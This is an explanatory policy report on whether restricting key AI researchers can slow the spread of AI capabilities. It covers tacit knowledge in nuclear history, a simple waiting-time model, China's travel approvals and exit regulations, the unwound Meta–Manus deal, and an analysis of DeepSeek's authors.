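# Restricting key AI researchers to slow the spread of advanced AI capabilities

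## How AI know-how spreads, and what limits on people can stop

Some governments and companies try to slow the spread of advanced artificial intelligence by restricting the people who know how to build it. China makes some AI staff ask for official permission before traveling abroad. The United States limits the help its citizens may give to certain foreign activities. Many employers use contracts that delay departing employees from joining a rival. These measures work alongside the better-known controls on AI chips.

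The case for restricting AI researchers is that some of the knowledge and skill needed to build an advanced system exists only in people who have done it, so keeping those people means keeping the ability. How well this works depends on how many people share the knowledge, how quickly outsiders could work it out for themselves, and whether the restriction covers the right people.

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI systems. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training on data with many specialised chips. A firm that obtains the finished file may be able to run the model within days without knowing how to build the next one. Limits on researchers mostly affect the spread of the ability to build models.

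Key personnel are the few people a government or company considers essential to a capability. The specialist pool is everyone skilled enough to contribute to it, including people nobody would think to list as key. Whoever draws up a list of key personnel can misjudge who in the pool is essential.

### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that they find hard to write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best-known argument that a strategic technology depends on it. The paper argues that designing nuclear weapons requires people's know-how as well as equations and diagrams. It concludes that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense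 be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to do something close to inventing them again.

Their first piece of evidence is that the physicists badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945, according to the book version of the argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on engineering tasks that had seemed trivial in theory.

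Copying the American plutonium bomb was slow even with inside knowledge of it. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers had Stalin's full backing but took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recalled in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work. Britain started from a better position because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped to write a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The British bomb took five years and had a different design from the original.

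Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to create an atomic industry in a war-damaged country, and the British project had fewer resources and competed with other parts of its own state for skilled staff. MacKenzie also concedes that the first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, even though most of the teams had no personal contact with an earlier one. He accepts that useful tacit knowledge can come from civilian nuclear power and ordinary weapons work, and that cruder designs may need less of it.

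Limits on people therefore seem more likely to delay the spread of AI know-how than to stop it. Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. He also notes that the United States had only about 50 fully fledged weapons designers at the height of the Cold War, and that each took roughly ten years to train. A list of key people limited to those designers would have missed the machinists and assemblers, whose tacit knowledge the weapons also depended on.

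Tacit knowledge also matters only for a limited time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with a special touch, but manufacturers later built that skill into a machine anyone could buy. Restricting those technicians would have been useful for only a few years.

### Six routes, one of them on foot

An AI capability can reach a rival in at least six ways.

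- People move. They change employers, go home after training, or advise somebody on the side. This is the main route for tacit knowledge. Dennis notes that early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, often could not get one working from the inventor's many papers and needed one of his students.
- Researchers publish papers, give talks and release code. This moves explicit knowledge, and at almost no cost.
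- Developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The law scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a count in which developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose ones) openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. The best open models still trail. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It achieved the most severe kind of software exploit in none of 41 tasks, where the most capable closed models averaged twenty.
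- A rival copies a model's outputs. It puts a great many questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers, which practitioners call distillation. The rival needs access to the model and nobody from the company that made it.
- Someone steals the weights, the code or internal documents. Abiri points to a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of its AI development.
- A rival works the method out for itself, without a person or document from the originator. This is independent rediscovery.

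The chance that outsiders will rediscover secret knowledge is easy to underrate. In 1964 the US government ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing of nuclear weapons could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources alone. They did, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts. A design is not enough to build a bomb, for all the reasons above, but it was the part that secrecy was meant to protect.

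AI research may be easier to rediscover than bomb-building because many ideas need little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their originators had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a high-end AI chip. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones takes far more chips. An outsider can therefore rediscover an idea without knowing whether it works at scale, which is a good reason to hire the people who ran the large experiments.

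A limit on people directly affects only the first route, the movement of people. It has a marginal effect on theft, since it may stop an insider from carrying secrets to a new employer, though Fuchs spied without changing jobs. It may also slow rediscovery by denying a rival experienced staff. It does not affect papers already in print, weights already on other people's computers or answers from a public model. An employer can forbid its researchers to publish, but that is a rule about information and would work even if the researchers travelled freely.

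It is harder to say how much know-how spreads through staff who change jobs. Abiri reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. All six routes were open throughout, so the figure shows how fast rivals caught up but not how much these staff contributed.

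Studies of job moves have the opposite weakness. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of some 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves out of AI-related jobs between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of hiring firms took 73% of the arrivals in 2022, up from about 56% in 2010. Yet the firms at the centre of the network changed more often than in other kinds of work. In the United States, about 73% of the central firms kept their place from one year to the next, compared with about 90% outside AI. If workers take the know-how with them, it is not staying permanently in a few firms. But the data don't show what the workers knew, and they cover only moves between firms with headquarters in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia). They therefore leave out the moves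 that worry governments most, such as those from America to China. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) also treats employee moves between listed companies as a channel for AI know-how, and acknowledges that it leaves out collaborations and shared platforms.

### Four kinds of instrument

The oldest approach is to stop people from leaving the country. A government can require exit approval, meaning official permission before each trip abroad, or impose an exit ban, a formal order against a named person that border officers enforce. Both restrict only travel, so a researcher who stays home can still write, publish and take video calls unless another rule prevents it.

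A state can also refuse visas to foreign students and staff, or deny them the knowledge once they arrive. American law does the latter through its "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Rules based on nationality are hard to apply in a mixed population. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in America. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

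The nuclear record suggests that the training of foreign scientists who then return home deserves more attention than it gets. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Western efforts after the Cold War concentrated on weapons scientists who might leave Russia, while Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

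Another approach is to bar people from helping a rival without relocating them. The United States does this with its US-person rule, which restricts what American citizens, residents and companies may do to support certain foreign activities, whatever goods are involved. The rule applies even when they are abroad, but it constrains only people who care about keeping their American status or staying out of an American court.

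Finally, companies restrict where employees can work next and what they can share. A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. An employee on garden leave still draws a salary but may not yet start at the new firm. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law require employees to keep specific information private.

Abiri argues that contracts and trade-secret law cannot contain the know-how that matters most. They may stop someone from disclosing a particular fact or file, but tacit expertise, methods and general insight still spread when researchers change jobs. Trade-secret law is not meant to prevent this, because it leaves employees free to use their general knowledge, skill and experience. As evidence of turnover, he cites a staffing company's survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs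 in the previous year.

The legal half of the argument is strong, but the turnover figure covers a much broader group than the researchers who advance the state of the art, and it doesn't measure what knowledge they took with them. Abiri's point also applies least to non-compete clauses and garden leave, which delay the move itself rather than restricting what the employee says afterwards. If people carry tacit knowledge with them whatever they have signed, then contracts are weak, but a government might want to stop those people from moving for the same reason.

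### A simple waiting-time model

Some arithmetic helps to show when stopping them would matter. The model that follows is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that n people hold a method, and that each passes it to a rival at an average rate of q times a year, by taking a job there, for instance. A government fully restricts k of them, so that they pass on nothing. Meanwhile the rival's own researchers rediscover the method at an average rate of r times a year. If these events are independent and the rates stay constant, the rates add up, and the method reaches the rival at a total rate of q(n − k) + r a year. The average wait is one divided by that rate:

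expected wait = 1 / (q(n − k) + r) years

| People who hold the method (n) | Restricted (k) | Rate per person (q) | Rediscovery rate (r) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 52 days |
| 300 | 30 | 0.02 | 1 | 57 days |
| 300 | 270 | 0.02 | 1 | 228 days |
| 300 | 300 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 year |
| 5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 years |
| 5 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10 years |

With 300 holders, somebody carries the method out about six times a year on average. Restricting thirty of them, which would be an ambitious list of key personnel, lengthens the average wait by only five days. Restricting everyone lengthens it to a year, but much of that gain comes at the end, with the last thirty people adding 137 days. A list that leaves out even a tenth of the pool therefore loses much of the benefit.

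When five people hold a method that is hard to rediscover, restricting all five adds five years to the expected wait. The two examples have the same person-to-person rate but differ in the number of holders and the difficulty of rediscovery. No restriction on the holders can push the expected wait beyond 1/r, where r is the rate of rediscovery.

The formula's biggest omission is that a rival may need more than one person to carry the method. The cyclotron students apparently could carry theirs alone, but the British bomb team had more than twenty people from Los Alamos and still had gaps. If the rival needs three arrivals instead of one, and rediscovery is ignored, the wait with 300 holders rises from two months to six, and restricting thirty people adds about twenty days instead of seven. If the three must come from different specialities, the wait depends mainly on the rarest one, and a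 government that could identify its few holders would gain a good deal more delay by restricting a short list of people. This is the best case for restricting key personnel, but it requires somebody to know which speciality is the rare one.

The model leaves out other factors that work in the opposite direction. Everyone who learns the method becomes another holder, so n grows. Papers and stolen files would add to the total rate, so each restricted person would matter less. The restrictions can also change the rates. A rival that cannot hire may spend more on its own research, and researchers who expect a travel ban may leave before it starts. A method is also of limited use to a rival without the chips to apply it.

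### Too many to hold, or few enough to watch

People who disagree about these limits often make different assumptions about how many people could pass on the know-how. Abiri looks at a large, international and mobile workforce, in which 47% of top AI researchers had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds as of 2022, and concludes that breakthroughs rarely stay within one institution or nation. On that view, a restriction might delay a particular person, but the knowledge eventually gets out through someone else.

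Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks the group of people able to advance the AI frontier is small enough to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty he starts from, estimates that group at thousands or tens of thousands. The n in the formula counts only the people who know one particular method, so it isn't quite the same as either number. It could be five people in a field of ten thousand or, a year after a popular paper, nearly everyone in the field.

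The two also have different goals for a restriction. A country that keeps its own researchers at home reduces q(n − k) but doesn't stop its rivals from making the same discoveries themselves. Scher proposes an international halt that would make the research itself illegal in every member state, which is meant to reduce r as well. Confiscating passports is not a workable way to keep thousands of people from a rival, but inspectors could perhaps interview that many.

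Restricting researchers can slow the spread of AI know-how only if people are still doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement on such restrictions takes effect. These systems are very easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them intrusively would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

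## China's travel approvals for AI staff, and the Manus case

China's government now decides trip by trip whether some leading AI staff may go abroad. For years it has limited the travel of prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives at state firms. In 2025 and 2026 it extended the practice to staff at private AI companies, where much of China's best talent works, and then to some of their families. It has also published two regulations relevant to the movement of technical staff, and forced Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to give up Manus, an AI company whose team had already left China.

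### From advice to approval

China's travel controls on AI staff began as advice. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden it. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March 2025 and attributes it to worries about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. Some engineers at private firms also had to report foreign trips to the authorities, but didn't always need permission.

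By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun to require people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important to get approval before travelling abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The firms affected included the technology group Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek. Officials had notified start-up founders, researchers and executives.

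In late September, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the requirement to relatives. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that government departments had already notified several people, and the sources expected Beijing to add more names. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. Bloomberg gave no specific reason for including relatives, but a likely one is that researchers have more reason to return from a conference if their families are still in China.

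Everything known about the approvals comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May or September, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond in May. Other outlets mostly repeated Bloomberg's account, so their coverage adds little evidence. The approvals probably exist, because the account fits how China has long treated nuclear scientists and state executives, and the sources described notices that particular people had received. The scope of the approvals is much less certain.

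### Whom the list covers

Officials reportedly choose people by assessing how important they are to the country, not by seniority or employer alone. This is sensible if the assessors understand the work, because a rule based on rank would include a chief executive who hasn't written code for years and miss a junior researcher who knows how to keep a large training run stable. Bloomberg's sources did not say who the assessors are.

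Bloomberg could not establish how many staff need approval, how senior they are or which roles officials might add. It's also not public how often officials refuse a trip, how long they take to decide or whether anyone can come off the list. These details determine how strict the policy is. The requirement is close to an exit ban if officials refuse most trips, but if they approve nearly all of them, it mostly makes people reluctant to ask and gives officials a record of who went where.

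DeepSeek's papers credit hundreds of authors, so a list limited to founders and well-known researchers would leave most people with relevant experience free to travel. A listed researcher may also be able to change jobs inside China and teach unlisted colleagues. By the waiting-time arithmetic above, a partial list adds little delay unless the people on it have rare knowledge or skills.

### Order No. 841

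The public regulation is Order No. 841 of the State Council, China's cabinet. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang signed it. The order appeared on 31 July 2026 and took effect on 15 September. Its 19 articles deal largely with travel warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that help people get travel documents. The article most relevant to AI staff is Article 4, which sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country.

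Two of these grounds have little to do with technology. One covers people who have served administrative detention for document fraud or illegal border crossing, and the other covers people who have committed offences abroad that endanger national security. Both carry bans of six months to three years. The remaining ground applies to a citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

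The commerce ministry and other relevant departments of the State Council make that decision, and immigration officers enforce it at the border. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) points out that the technology ground has no fixed time limit. An engineer barred for breaking a technology-transfer rule therefore has no assurance of when the ban will end, whereas a ban for forgery ends within three years of the forger completing the penalty.

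Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge it. The authority may skip this if notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Since this ground for a ban concerns technological security, officials could probably use the exception often. A person might then learn of the ban only at the airport, where immigration officers have to tell them only what the deciding authority has instructed them to pass on.

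Lawyers and commentators disagree about how broadly Article 4 applies. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, treats it as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who may endanger national security, even if they haven't breached export-control law. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read it more narrowly. They say a person can be banned only if they have broken a relevant rule and may also endanger industrial or technological security, so officials cannot ban someone solely because of their occupation or employer.

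The text supports Song and Guan's reading of the technology ground, because the provision starts with a citizen who has violated something. But "other regulations" leaves open which rules count, and "may endanger" means officials don't need to show any harm. A Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026) took "may endanger" to mean that the authorities will act as a precaution. The violation could also be easy to commit. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could amount to a cross-border transfer of controlled technology.

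News reports can make the order sound like the approval list put into law. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story, called the measures sweeping travel restrictions. Song and Guan stress that the order creates no new general system of exit approval. They also distinguish the internal permission an organisation requires of its own people from a ban that a competent authority sends to the border. Their distinction concerns public officials, and the AI approvals don't fit it neatly because government agencies impose them on people in private firms.

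| | Reported approval list | Exit ban under Article 4 (technology ground) |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | None known | Order No. 841 |
| Who is covered | People judged important to the country, and some relatives | A citizen who has broken export-control, technology-transfer or other rules and may endanger industrial or technological security |
| Who decides | Government agencies that Bloomberg did not name | Commerce and other State Council departments |
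| What the person is told | That trips need approval | Facts, reasons, legal basis and remedies, with exceptions for security and criminal cases |
| How long it lasts | Not known | No fixed term |
| Effect | Must ask before each trip | May not leave |

The technology ground of Article 4 would not justify stopping a listed executive's teenage child from going on a school trip, since the child has presumably broken no export-control rule. The reported approvals for family members must therefore rest on some other authority, or on the fact that few families would choose to challenge them.

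There appears to be no public case so far of officials using Article 4 against an AI worker. But the rule was only about three weeks old in early October 2026, and the exceptions to its notice requirement would make a case easy to hide. Beijing had shown before the rule existed that it could stop AI founders from leaving the country.

### Manus: the people had already left

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, and that summer it recast itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Other staff moved to Singapore with the headquarters. On 29 December 2025, Meta bought the company for about $2 billion.

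Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards, although Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. Singapore could not protect the founders once they were in China. CISTEC notes that this happened before Order No. 841 gave such bans a clear legal basis. Song and Guan trace the power to impose them to an article of the 2013 exit and entry law, so the order may have made an old practice more explicit without adding much to it.

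In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus, and Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. Meta had by then begun integrating Manus's team and technology, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*, which cites CNBC.

Separating Meta and Manus took months. From early June, Meta kept Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta also told its own staff to stop relying on Manus, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back.

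In August Manus told some users it would delete the data they had generated since the day of the purchase, citing "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" in a note quoted by *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Founders and investors then bought the company back, and in September it announced that it was independent again. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) reports that on 8 October Manus's parent announced it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors such as the Chinese internet group Tencent took part. Neither Exame nor UA.News mentions whether the two co-founders can travel again.

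### What an unwound sale gives back

Beijing recovered a good deal. Meta lost its ownership of Manus, its control over the product and its claim on the team's future work. The founding team is staying with Manus. The business also seems to be worth having. *AI Agents for Business Get a $500M Vote as Manus Goes Independent* (Under30CEO, 2026) reports that in June The Information put Manus's annualised revenue at $400 million to $500 million, up from about $100 million six months earlier. That figure extrapolates recent revenue to a full year and has not been audited.

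Engineers from Meta and Manus could work together for about five months between the purchase and the data barrier. Meta can delete files and close accounts, but it cannot remove what its engineers learned from their new colleagues, and Chinese officials could not easily check what that was. Under30CEO reports that Meta launched its own personal agent in September 2026, and nothing in the report connects it with Manus. If Meta's engineers had learned a useful way to test agents or recover from agents' mistakes, the finished product probably would not show where they had learned it.

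Meta's potential gain was probably limited, though. Manus's agent had abilities similar to those of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that plans and carries out research on the web, so at least one American company had worked out how to build something comparable for itself. In the waiting-time model, this means rediscovery was fast or had already happened, and keeping Manus's engineers away from Meta could do little to delay the general capability. Access to them may still have saved Meta some time and trial and error.

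Reversing the sale also didn't bring Manus back to China. Exame describes the company as independent and doesn't report that its staff in Singapore have returned. An engineer there could presumably still resign and apply to Meta, since the April decision concerned investment in the company. Having relatives in China or planning to go home might discourage an engineer from doing so. A government's influence over people who have left depends heavily on such ties, which vary from person to person.

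The case probably matters more for future founders than for Meta. Moving a company to Singapore, letting go of its Chinese staff and selling to an American buyer had looked like a way out of Beijing's jurisdiction. Founders now know that the authorities may cancel such a sale after the buyer has paid, and may keep founders in China while deciding. This might deter some sales, but it might also persuade founders to start their companies abroad.

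### The rule on sending technical staff abroad

A regulation on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026 makes it riskier to copy Manus's move. China's cabinet approved the regulation, State Council Order No. 837, on 17 April, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). Beijing blocked the Manus sale that same month, but the regulation has 34 articles and must have been in preparation well before then.

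Its Article 13 bars investors from taking technology out of China if Chinese law prohibits exporting it, and requires them to get a licence if its export is restricted. Investors also may not get round these rules by relocating technical staff overseas, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training abroad. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that some investors had regarded these practices as a grey area because no rule expressly forbade them.

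Article 13 is better suited than a travel rule to controlling the spread of tacit knowledge. An engineer who stays in Beijing and coaches a team in Singapore by video has complied with any limit on trips abroad, but the investor who arranged the coaching may have broken Article 13. The article also covers a founder who sends five engineers overseas when none of them is on the list of people who need approval to travel.

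The prohibition covers only technology that China prohibits or restricts for export, so it doesn't ban every overseas posting. It applies to investors and their arrangements, so an engineer who takes a job with a foreign company may fall outside it, although ordinary export-control law could still apply. Mayer Brown reads "investors" as including individual founders living in China, and perhaps foreign founders who have to spend time there to run the business.

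Article 28 lets investment review officials order companies to sell what they have acquired, even after a deal is complete. This makes the Manus remedy a general rule. A buyer of a Chinese-founded AI company now has to check where the technology was developed and how the engineers came to be abroad, as well as where the company is registered. If Article 13 had applied in the summer of 2025, Manus might have needed a licence for its move, provided its technology was on a control list.

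### Beijing's case

The Chinese government has not publicly acknowledged the approval list or published a defence of it. Its defence of Order No. 841 is mostly about safe travel and honest paperwork. The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) cites Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, who noted that people made more than 697 million trips across China's borders in 2025 and argued that the order protects travellers and makes their remedies clearer. These arguments do not explain why an AI researcher at a private firm should need permission to attend a conference.

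The behaviour of foreign companies provides a better argument. Meta has offered AI experts bonuses of $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, so it evidently thinks that a few individuals matter. From Beijing's point of view, if the highest bidder can hire such people, China could lose in a month what a Chinese firm took years to develop.

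Chinese officials also have the example of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The columnist quoted by Asia Times claims that American and Japanese projects in Australia and Texas relied on Chinese specialists to solve purity problems. After an apparent wave of resignations at state producers, authorities in parts of China tried barring key staff from working for similar overseas companies for three years after leaving, marking internal documents so that leaked copies would set off an alert, and making core employees' relatives apply well before going abroad.

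These measures closely resemble the later treatment of AI executives. But experts in separating metals are probably harder to replace than most AI researchers, because much of their skill comes from running particular industrial plants. The pilots may therefore have suited rare earths better than they suit AI. Asia Times gives no measurement of their effect, and the observers it cites thought the measures fell short.

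### Leaving early, or staying away

A travel restriction can drive away the people it is meant to keep. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Tom's Hardware adds that Chinese researchers already overseas may decide not to return. Both are predictions, and neither outlet reports how many people have changed their plans.

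China's travel approvals could plausibly give AI engineers who hope to work abroad a reason to leave before doing work that would attract officials' attention. Officials judge people by their importance, so success makes an engineer more likely to be listed. Because the rules now extend to families, a promotion could also affect where a spouse may travel or a child may study.

Travel approvals could drive away as many AI specialists as they keep in China, even if they affect only a small fraction of younger specialists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approvals cover 200 people and stop six of them a year from leaving for good. If 6,000 younger specialists worry about being added to the list, and that worry makes an extra one in a thousand leave each year, China loses six others. Beijing might still accept the exchange, because those six probably know less than the six who stayed.

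Early departures and missed returns also affect capability diffusion differently. A young engineer who leaves China in 2026 takes little of the know-how that Chinese firms will develop in 2028. A researcher who stays in California takes nothing out of China, but China loses what that person could have brought back. The policy might therefore slow the spread of know-how from China while weakening the AI industry it is supposed to protect.

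In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, makes a different prediction about the combined effect of American visa limits, export controls and Chinese scrutiny. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving because they have the money and contacts, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. If Li is right, ordinary obstacles may hold back the wide pool of specialists more than a list of famous names does. China's travel approvals could change the prediction for the elite, since they apply to the people Li expects to remain mobile.

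### What the figures can tell us

The best recent numbers come from Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China, a research centre. They examined 10,280 researchers, around 40% of those with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that 41% of them worked in China and 34% in the United States, whereas in 2022 the United States led by 46% to 27%. Among those with a Chinese undergraduate degree, 69% worked in China, up from 57%.

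Ma attributes part of the change to a strong domestic industry, with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and to pay that is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. The study also lists American entry barriers as a probable cause. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already described a stronger pull from China's AI industry and lasting effects of the pandemic, including daily flights between China and the United States that stayed below 30% of their earlier level even after China reopened in 2023.

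This evidence supports the view that inducements keep more researchers than bans do, since China made large gains before anyone reported exit approvals at its private firms. But the study cannot directly compare the two methods, because its sample predates the approvals. The advice to avoid America was already circulating, and nobody has separated its effect from that of better jobs or harder visas. The sample also consists of conference authors, and *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities top the study's ranking of workplaces. Academics there may respond differently from a DeepSeek engineer or a start-up founder.

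The same figures give a rough idea of how many people the approvals might discourage from returning. About 57% of the sample had a Chinese first degree, and 31% of those, or roughly 1,800 people, worked outside China. Officials in Beijing cannot restrict their travel until they come home, so some may stay abroad. American employers also still attract them. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with Chinese undergraduate degrees rose by four percentage points.

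China is meanwhile trying hard to attract researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that it has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, but struggles to recruit foreigners. Money has worked in individual cases. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen recalls that Song-Chun Zhu moved from the University of California, Los Angeles, to Beijing in 2020 for a generously funded institute. Yen thinks the new restrictions may help China keep its key people, but he also warns scientists that going back can mean losing the freedom to leave. No published figures yet show how many researchers have turned down Chinese offers because of that risk.

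## DeepSeek's authors: a core of 31 in a pool of 356

DeepSeek is one of the Chinese companies whose staff reportedly need permission to travel abroad. It is unusually easy to study from outside because its technical papers name hundreds of the people who worked on its models. Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, a Stanford master's student when the work began, have twice used those names to find out where DeepSeek's researchers trained and worked. They mainly wanted to know whether America was losing its lead in AI talent. They also found that the same 31 authors appear on every main paper, in a pool that has grown to 356, which bears on whether a short list of people could hold most of DeepSeek's know-how.

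### From author lists to careers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) studies the 223 people credited on the five main papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and January 2025. The last of these papers was on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers and their authors, to collect each person's publications, citations and institutions going back to 1989. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201, then put the affiliations in date order to see who had moved between countries.

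Johnston and Zegart's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adds the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4. They applied a stricter rule for including authors, but the pool still grew by 60%.

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
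| Of those, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Authors with any US affiliation, past or present | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, authors on every paper | 501 (about 700 according to the update) | about 1,200 |

Ten of the 31 had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 with a US affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States loses researchers it has trained and also fails to attract leading researchers produced by China.

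American limits on visas or teaching could do little about researchers who never come to the US, so they could have affected at most the 80 people with a US affiliation. Johnston and Zegart also found that how long researchers had spent in America did not predict whether they stayed. But only 13 people had spent five years or more there, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Who the 31 are

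Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people on every paper the "Key Team". A group that stays together while a company produces one strong model after another could well be essential to that company. Almost all of the 31 worked in research and engineering, and they were cited more than the average DeepSeek author.

The two researchers' definition of the group also explains much of its stability. Nobody who joined after the first paper can enter it, so membership partly measures seniority. The group's size depends heavily on one paper, about a coding model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had only 39 authors. Another 50 people co-wrote four of the first five papers. At most eight of them co-wrote the coding paper, since the Key Team made up the other 31 authors, so at least 42 missed only that paper. Without it, the core would have had at least 73 members. An engineer who kept the training of V3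 on track but didn't work on the coding model is not in the Key Team.

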